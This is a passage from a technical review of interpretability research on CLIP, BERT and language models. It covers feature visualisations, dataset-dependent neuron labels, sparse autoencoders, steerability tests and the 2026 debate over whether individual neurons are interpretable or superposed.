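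The cut-off for a strong activation matters too. On a bell curve, 83% of the images above three standard deviations are below 3.5, so most of the "strong" examples only just qualify. Zhou and colleagues point out that moving the cut-off slightly can therefore replace many of them. In a simulation with points instead of images, they raised the target average activation from 6 to 6.08. This changed about 3.2% of the selection with a hard cut-off, and 1.5% when they gave every point a weight that rose smoothly with its activation. Both changes are small, but a researcher who looks at only nine images could notice the difference.

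### Labels that depend on the dataset

The choice of dataset can change a label completely. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most activated neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. They used about 625,000 sentences from four collections. Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each of the three collections they describe:

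| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences have in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Passages from Wikipedia | They begin with a date and describe an event |
| Novels | Someone takes an object out of a pocket, coat or bag |

Someone who saw only the Quora questions might confidently have called it a song neuron. Across all four collections, the 25 neurons examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

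Bolukbasi and colleagues also checked how easily people see patterns. Two people looked for a pattern in each group of ten sentences, without knowing whether the group was random. Both saw one in 14% of the random groups and in 80% of the groups of sentences that most activated a neuron. But both also saw one in 82% of the groups of sentences that scored highest along a random direction, which is a randomly weighted sum of all the neurons. So a consistent set of top examples doesn't show that the neuron is special.

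Their explanation is partly geometric. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, and each collection occupies its own region of the vector space. The ten sentences that lie furthest in any direction often come from the same small cluster, so they have something in common even if the direction has no single meaning. Some patterns may also be imaginary, since a few annotators reported patterns much more often than others did.

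Part of the disagreement between collections might come from differences in activation strength. The ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of comparisons between two collections. In the rest, every top-ten sentence from one collection activated the neuron more than every top-ten sentence from the other. This is a reason to compare activations as well as labels when using two datasets.

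BERT reads text, so the size of this effect in CLIP is uncertain, but something similar happens with images. CLIP-Dissect, for instance, labelled far fewer output neurons correctly when Oikarinen and Weng switched its probe images from ImageNet to CIFAR-100. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) shows the top five images for neurons in OpenCLIP ViT-L/14. The images look coherent for neurons with close counterparts in other models and mixed for the others. The article warns that this sample is too small to prove much, and five images from one dataset could produce the same illusion as Bolukbasi's sentences.

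### The case for using the pictures anyway

One reply to these criticisms is that the experiments mostly tested Olah and colleagues' 2017 method, and that newer pictures are better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes MACO's own covering test, in which MACO did better than older visualisations, but all the units tested were output classes.

Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to judge VITAL's pictures. For hidden neurons, participants rated VITAL's pictures a better match than MACO's to photographs that activate the neuron. For output classes, participants described the pictures in their own words, and their descriptions of VITAL's were much closer to the right class. The ratings for hidden neurons are less impressive than they seem, because VITAL uses such photographs as references. It would probably do well on the same-path test for the same reason. Neither the ratings nor the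 descriptions show that VITAL's pictures are more useful than the photographs themselves.

Looking at several pictures is better than relying on one, and Borowski's participants improved when they saw more. But nine feature visualisations still helped them less than nine photographs. Faceted visualisation could do better for multimodal neurons, but the prediction experiments didn't test it.

The most convincing defence of using the pictures is that they only have to suggest a hypothesis, which the researcher then tests in another way. Goh and colleagues got the idea for the "meow" attack by looking at CLIP's neurons, and the attack's success doesn't depend on whether the original pictures were faithful. Optimisation can also reveal things a researcher wouldn't think to look for, such as the name of a South African television drama. Geirhos and colleagues similarly recommend using feature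 visualisations to explore but not to confirm, and always together with dataset examples, although they note that people can manipulate those too.

### A checklist for testing a picture

Suppose a feature visualisation of a CLIP neuron shows a crying face, and a researcher thinks the neuron stands for grief. Each of these tests could refute a different part of that idea:

| Test | Claim it can refute | Result that would refute it |
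|---|---|---|
| Optimise several pictures, with different starting points and facets | One picture shows everything that activates the neuron | Some pictures show rain or dark rooms and no faces |
| Compare activations in earlier layers | The picture activates the neuron the way photographs do | The picture is no closer to photographs of grief than unrelated photographs are |
| Have people predict activations, with uninformative pictures as a control | The picture helps people understand the neuron | People do equally well with the uninformative pictures |
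| Cover or edit the tears | The tears activate the neuron | The activation stays the same |
| Look at images from every level of activation | The neuron usually responds to grief | At medium levels, most images are ordinary portraits |
| Repeat the search with another dataset | The label doesn't depend on the dataset | The top images in the new dataset show funerals, but also formal clothes at weddings |
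| Compare with random directions | Consistent top images set this neuron apart | Random directions have equally consistent top images |
| Measure precision and recall | "Grief" covers what the neuron responds to, and little else | Most images of grief don't activate it |
| Ablate the neuron | CLIP needs this neuron to recognise grief | The match with "grief" doesn't change |

A negative result doesn't always mean the idea is wrong. If ablation changes nothing, other neurons may have compensated. If people can't predict the activations, the neuron may still have a clear meaning that the pictures show poorly. For CLIP, the second dataset should include drawings and images of words.

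Most of these tests need only a computer and someone to look at the results. The prediction test costs much more. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that running theirs on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and about $25,000. It therefore makes sense to save this test for neurons that have already passed the cheaper ones.

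## Whether single neurons are the right unit

The tests in the checklist assume that a neuron is worth explaining on its own. For several years much of the field doubted this, because many neurons respond to unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) wrote that the neuron isn't "a natural unit for human understanding", and many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped make the case against neurons while at OpenAI, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence.

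### Why a network might mix concepts

The best-known polysemantic neuron is a unit called 4e:55 in Inception V1, which responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks mix concepts like this to save space. Here is an invented layer with four neurons that represents six concepts:

| Concept | Neurons that fire |
|---|---|
| Ship | 1 and 2 |
| Car | 1 and 3 |
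| Grief | 1 and 4 |
| Snow | 2 and 3 |
| Banana | 2 and 4 |
| Clock | 3 and 4 |

Neuron 1 has no clear meaning by itself, since it fires for ships, cars and grief. But each pair of neurons identifies one concept, so a later layer can tell the concepts apart. The scheme fails only when concepts appear together. For example, a ship with a clock makes all four neurons fire, and so does a car with a banana. If each concept appears in one picture in 1,000, independently of the others, any given two appear together in only about one picture in a million, so this ambiguity is rare.

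In a real network, each concept would be a direction in the space of activations. A layer with thousands of neurons can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has neurons. If networks use these extra directions to represent concepts, the direction is the right unit to study, and a single neuron's activation reflects only a mixture of many directions.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an Alignment Forum post, gives three other ways for a neuron to respond to several concepts. The simplest needs only two neurons and two concepts. Suppose "ship" raises the activation of both neurons, while "car" raises the first and lowers the second. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, although the layer has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

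### Training an SAE on CLIP

An SAE tries to recover the separate concepts from the mixture. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained SAEs on CLIP ViT-L/14 as follows:

1. Run CLIP on the photographs in ImageNet and save the class token's vector, $v$, after a chosen layer. It has 1,024 numbers.
2. Compute an activation for every feature, $z=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{T}(v-b)\big)$. The SAE can have as many features as $v$ has numbers, or up to 64 times as many.
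3. Keep the strongest activations, about 20 per image, and set the others to zero. This is the job of $\sigma$.
4. Rebuild the vector from the features that remain, $\hat v=W_{\text{dec}}^{T}z+b$.
5. Adjust the two matrices and $b$ to reduce the error, $\|v-\hat v\|^2$, and repeat for 100,000 batches of 4,096 vectors. CLIP itself doesn't change.

Simpler SAEs skip step 3 and instead add a penalty to the error, $\lambda\|z\|_1$, which grows with the sum of the activations. In a variant called a Matryoshka SAE, the first sixteenth of the features must also rebuild the vector on their own, as must two larger groups. This encourages the first features to learn broad concepts and leaves finer ones to later features.

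The SAE learns its features without labels. It can use only 20 of them for each image, so it does best if each feature stands for something that often explains a large part of a vector, such as the presence of a koala.

The reconstruction is incomplete. One of these SAEs accounted for 31.3% of the variation in CLIP's vectors with one feature per image, 66.8% with 20, and 74.9% with 50. A researcher who studies only the features, even at 20 to 50 per image, therefore misses a quarter to a third of the variation, which could also encode concepts.

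### Measuring whether a unit has one meaning

Pach and colleagues also proposed a monosemanticity score, which is high if the images that activate a unit resemble each other. They rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and take the average similarity of all pairs of images, weighted by the activations:

$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\tilde a_m}$$

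Here $\tilde a_n$ is the rescaled activation for image $n$, and $s_{nm}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images $n$ and $m$ from DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions.

In a test of whether people agree with the score, 71 participants saw pairs of image grids. Each grid had the 16 images that most activated one unit, and participants picked the grid whose images looked more alike. Across 1,000 questions, the majority of three answers matched the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5% when they differed by more than 0.8.

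The SAE features did far better than CLIP's original units. The best original unit scored 0.01 in each of the five layers tested. The best feature of an ordinary SAE scored between 0.57 and 0.73 when the SAE had no more features than the vector has dimensions, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many.

This gap is weaker evidence about neurons than it seems. The original units here are the coordinates of the class token or of CLIP's output vector, not the hidden units of an MLP block. They take both positive and negative values, so a typical image has a rescaled activation near the middle of the scale. Suppose ten koala photographs have activations of 1 and similarities of 0.8, and 990 unrelated photographs have similarities of 0. If the unrelated photographs have activations of 0, the unit scores 0.8. If they have activations of about 0.5, it scores less than 0.001, even though the same ten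 koala photographs still activate it most. The score therefore favors units that are inactive on most images, as step 3 forces SAE features to be. The user study can't correct for this, because participants saw only the top images.

The blind ratings of vision transformers, in which SAE features beat raw neurons in every layer, are better evidence for SAEs.

### Clear features that don't steer

A useful feature should also change what a model does. Pach and colleagues tested this in LLaVA, which uses CLIP's image encoder to answer questions about pictures. They gave it a white image, asked for a short love poem and gradually raised the activation of a feature for pencils. The poem took on the attributes of a pencil and eventually was only about pencils. When they gave the feature for knives a negative activation, LLaVA stopped mentioning the knives on a cutting board but still described the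 strawberries.

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, checked how many features behave this well. Their SAE had 65,536 features and was trained on activations from layer 22 of the same CLIP model. They measured interpretability with CLIP-Dissect, which scores how well a feature's activations match its best label. To measure steerability, they forced the feature to a fixed value, had LLaVA describe a white image in one word, and compared that word with the label.

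They repeated the analysis with UnCLIP, a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that generates a new image from a CLIP image vector. A feature counts as high on a measure if it scores above the average for its SAE. The last row is a simple calculation of how many features would be high on both measures if the measures were independent.

| | LLaVA | UnCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| High on both | 18.8% | 11.9% |
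| Interpretable only | 19.9% | 14.5% |
| Steerable only | 25.0% | 42.8% |
| Low on both | 36.3% | 30.8% |
| Expected to be high on both by chance | 17.0% | 14.4% |

The first and last rows are close, so the clarity of a feature's label barely predicts whether the feature can steer the output. This differs slightly from a trade-off, in which clearer features would steer worse. Steerability also isn't a fixed property of a concept. Across 1,329 concepts that Kulkarni and colleagues trained for both LLaVA and UnCLIP, the steerability scores in the two systems had a correlation of only 0.06, although the systems use different CLIP models and layers.

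Setting cut-offs at the average also makes it impossible for most features to rate well. When Kulkarni and colleagues instead set the steerability threshold at 0.173, the average for CLIP's original layer-22 units, 29% of the features were high on both measures. The SAE features averaged 0.232, so they steer LLaVA better than the original units, but those units are again coordinates of CLIP's vectors, not MLP neurons. Joseph and colleagues compared SAE features with neurons and found that similar proportions of each could steer CLIP.

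Many concepts had no SAE feature. The SAE covered 96.3% of the 1,197 concepts in Broden, but only 61.9% of a list of 3,000 common English words and 28.0% of a list of 20,000. The method penalises long lists because it gives each feature only one label, so near-synonyms can't share a feature. But the SAE also missed 27% to 45% of the concepts in two lists based on ImageNet, the dataset used to train it. Like RN50x4, which had no San Francisco neuron, an SAE may lack a unit for a concept that CLIP can recognise.

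Kulkarni and colleagues address this by deleting the least useful features and training new ones for concepts that the user names. On average, this raised interpretability by 32.1% and steerability by 14.5%. However, the user has to choose the concepts in advance, and Joseph and colleagues point out that the concepts chosen for such methods may not match what the model has learned.

### Features in image generators

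Researchers can use SAE features with Stable Diffusion in two ways, each suited to a different question. In UnCLIP, the features belong to CLIP's image encoder, and the generator only shows their effect. A researcher raises a feature in CLIP's vector for a blank image and has the generator draw the result. This produces a picture of the feature quickly and without optimisation, but many of the pictures are noisy. They also depend on how the generator renders the changed vector, which may lie far from any vector that a real photograph would give.

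Other researchers train the SAE on the diffusion model itself. Pach and colleagues list four such studies, including one on SDXL Turbo, a faster version of SDXL. Results for removing concepts were mixed. SAeUron, for example, removed unrelated objects along with Van Gogh's style. The feature that removed most nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 belonged to its text encoder, so that result doesn't show how the denoiser represents nudity. No study seems to compare the denoiser's SAE features with its native neurons on the same concepts and include randomly chosen units as a control. Without such a study, it's hard to say that SAEs have solved the problem of polysemantic neurons in diffusion models.

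### A second look at cats and cars

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, returned to the two examples that had persuaded many researchers of superposition. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese press report on the essay, the first example, neuron 4e:55, detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. The outline of a cat's face, the front of a car, the faces of foxes, some flames and some jets of water all have this shape.

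*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a second Chinese report, describes how the team reached this conclusion. They changed the optimisation so that the image had to activate the network along the same path as real photographs. They also found that round things, such as balls, wheels and round faces, inhibit the neuron. The older feature visualisations had misled people because ImageNet has so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the optimised images.

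The V-shape interpretation is more convincing than a looser common theme because it explains the response to flames, which "cats and cars" doesn't, and also fits the images that inhibit the neuron. A better test would be to use drawings of plain V shapes, or gradually round off a cat's face, and see whether the neuron's activation changes as expected.

The second example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah had thought the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination. In the new analysis, according to 高, the team traced and ablated the connections and concluded that the "dog" neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides. This helps to recognise cars as well as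 dogs. Cammarata says this was the only such circuit that he and Olah showed, and that he knows of no other published example.

If Cammarata is right about both examples, the classic illustrations of superposition in vision models don't show superposition, but it could still occur.

### Newer architecture and smaller layers

Researchers had also found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of Inception V1. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture. A ConvNeXt of similar size, trained on the same data, has residual connections, which carry information past a layer unchanged, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes and found the same kind of order in all of them. A small network might have one neuron for cars, while a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

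Two earlier results suggest caution about this remarkable figure. Zimmermann and colleagues' participants could predict the units of newer networks no better than those of Inception V1. Their test covered many layers and used only extreme images, so it could have missed an improvement at the end of the network, but a change from almost none to 99% should have had some visible effect on the results. In BERT, annotators found patterns in the top-activating sentences for most random directions. It would help to know how many random directions in ConvNeXt's last layer look as easy to interpret as its neurons. That layer is also one step away from a list of ImageNet classes, which could make its neurons line up with nameable things, whereas CLIP has no such list.

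Cammarata's most direct test of superposition was to shrink layer 3b of Inception V1, which signals cannot bypass. He cut it from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Under superposition, one would expect each of the ten neurons to respond to unrelated things. He reported that all ten were still interpretable but covered more. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two neurons covered a variety of round shapes.

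The choice of layer matters because sharing a neuron works when concepts rarely appear together, as with the ship and the clock. Almost every photograph contains curves at many angles, so curves would constantly cause interference if they shared neurons with unrelated concepts, and the superposition hypothesis gives little reason to expect them to. A late layer, which represents rarer things such as fireboats and bow ties, would be a harder test of Cammarata's view.

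高 also reports that SAE features responded to a range of things several times wider than the original neurons did. Cammarata takes this as a sign that the SAE created some of the structure it was supposed to uncover. Pach and colleagues found the reverse in CLIP, but they used a score that favours sparse units and looked at coordinates instead of neurons, so the two results don't really contradict each other.

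### How a neuron might grow

Cammarata still has to explain why so many neurons respond to things that look unrelated, and proposes recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by responding to one thing and adds related ones during training. In a language model, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last steps would call the neuron polysemantic.

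Cammarata traces the idea to a forgotten subsection of the 2021 article on CLIP's multimodal neurons, probably the one on conjoined neurons, such as the neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Recursive generalisation would explain why conjoined neurons also respond to associated things that don't share the spelling. The neuron would first respond to the letters "Phil", then to the Philippines, and then to other things associated with the country.

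A chain of associations can connect almost anything, so anyone could make up a story for any pair of concepts after the fact. In 高's example, a neuron that responds to rapeseed flowers comes to respond to broccoli by way of yellow things, round things and dogs in a field. The idea that neurons pick up concepts this way is testable only if it predicts something in advance, such as the order in which the responses appear during training. Cammarata has watched neurons develop, including some of the least legible ones in a retrained Inception V1, and reports that they spread to neighbouring concepts.

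### Evidence from language models

Most of the numbers in favour of neurons come from language models. In 2023 an OpenAI project that Cammarata started could explain only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. In an initial audit of Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, Cammarata's team counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". They estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. The methods and models differ too much to treat the higher figure as a measure of progress.

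Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) followed up the essay with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks, called experts. When they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced what made each neuron fire and how later neurons used it. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second role for tornadoes. The two words end alike, which is reminiscent of the conjoined neurons in CLIP.

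The team then had AI agents run experiments and write a description of each neuron. A second model, given only the description, was 95% accurate at distinguishing random text from passages that made the neuron fire. Models could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is activation maximisation without a gradient. The result is readable text, as with DEXTER's prompts, and it shows that the description captures something that drives the neuron. But the text is a super-stimulus, and CLIP's Africa neuron showed that a neuron's strongest responses can be very different from its ordinary ones.

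In another test, described by DeepTech深科技, agents used the descriptions of 200 random neurons to write new examples and near misses. Of the new examples that could be evaluated, 76% activated the neuron strongly, compared with 11% of the near misses. The descriptions did well, but the test doesn't show whether neurons have only one meaning. If the invented neuron for ships, cars and grief were labelled "ships", new sentences about ships would activate it and near misses about lakes and harbours wouldn't, so the test would miss cars and grief. The detection test is better at catching this because the judge has to recognise whatever made the neuron fire, but the random text used for contrast is easy to tell apart from text that activates the neuron.

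Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined which concepts a neuron's output carries each time it fires. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes "John" both in a context about password cracking, where it refers to the program John the Ripper, and in one about the Gospels, where it refers to the evangelist. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged only by those contexts, and an automatic description based on what activates it didn't mention John.

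They also found that a fact is spread over many neurons, but that these usually stand for something related to it. Similarly, the Trump neuron helps CLIP represent Mike Pence. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steer language models about as well as trained methods do, although classifiers trained on labelled examples usually detect harmful text better than neurons do.

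Work from outside Goodfire and Anthropic points to the same conclusion. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do.

### What the critics say

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, counting how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron has a clear meaning, 286,000 are too many for a person to read to understand one token of output.

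They also found a possible reason why neurons in mixture-of-experts models look selective. An expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it. If these are mostly about chemistry, its neurons will seem to specialise in chemistry, even though the router did much of the sorting. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when the tokens were grouped by a simple clustering method. The group hasn't tested this on Tigges and colleagues' model, where the router's choice of expert depends less on which token it receives. The study doesn't show that neurons have several unrelated functions, because it counted neurons without labelling them.

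In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) questions the choice of text. The post argues that explanations matter most in unfamiliar situations, and its author would like to see them tested on gibberish, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. BERT's "song" neuron is a good reason to take this concern seriously, because its meaning changed with every collection of sentences.

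The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one thing, as Cammarata notes in a footnote. If weaker activations count, a neuron responds to more related things. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds to steam engines. Considering only strong activations, Cammarata estimates from a few small samples that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures. He reasonably treats any single score as a rough guide, but this means the disagreement is partly about definitions, as with CLIP's neuron for ships and cars.

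*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises a piece in MIT Technology Review, reports that some well-known researchers were unimpressed by the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture. Cammarata agrees that it's still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, which is central to the superposition hypothesis.

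### What would decide the question for CLIP

The evidence about CLIP itself is older or comes from SAE studies, such as those by Pach and colleagues, Kulkarni and colleagues, and Joseph and colleagues, all on CLIP's vision transformers. Cammarata's results come mainly from ImageNet classifiers and language models, and the other 2026 studies of neurons used language models, so their findings apply to CLIP only by analogy. The analogy is closest for CLIP's ResNets. They have residual connections, and Goh and colleagues, using the tools of 2021, judged 76% of a sample of neurons in RN50x4 interpretable, far more than anyone found in Inception V1's last layer. But they also judged 18% polysemantic, and Gandelsman and colleagues found apparently unrelated words in the contributions of the transformer's neurons. The analogy is weaker still for Stable Diffusion's denoiser, because none of the 2026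 studies covers neurons whose role may change between denoising steps.

The two views do make different predictions about neurons with more than one apparent job:

| | Superposition | Recursive generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| The jobs of one neuron | No more alike than random pairs of concepts, and perhaps less, since concepts that rarely meet interfere least | Alike in looks, meaning or spelling |
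| Images halfway between two jobs | Little activation | Strong activation |
| Order during training | No particular order | One job first, then a bridge, then the other |
| The same layer with fewer neurons | More unrelated jobs per neuron | Broader jobs that are still related |
| How later layers use the neuron | In combination with others that settle which job applies | Often directly, as evidence for either |

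The first row is the easiest to test. Researchers could take 200 neurons from a late layer of CLIP and have people describe two concepts that each neuron responds to, using photographs, drawings and printed words that activate it at several strengths. They could then shuffle the descriptions to pair concepts from different neurons, and ask new judges which pairs belong together. The shuffled pairs contain exactly the same concepts, so a judge who can find a link between any two concepts would have no advantage. If each judgement compares one real pair with one shuffled pair, guessing would be right about 100 times out of 200. A result of 140 would be more than five standard deviations above chance, and hard to reconcile with arbitrary packing.

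The judges who rate the neurons should also rate SAE features and random directions from the same layer. These should be chosen to fire about as often as the neurons, because sparsity alone can make a unit look easy to interpret. A label that passes this comparison should then predict both when the unit activates and how it affects the output. For example, activating the unit on a blank image should raise the image's match with a sentence that describes the labeled concept.

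The third and fourth rows need new CLIP models, trained with different layer widths and saved at regular intervals. Small models would be enough to start with, as long as their training data includes enough captions and lettering for neurons like the one for Philadelphia and Philip to form.
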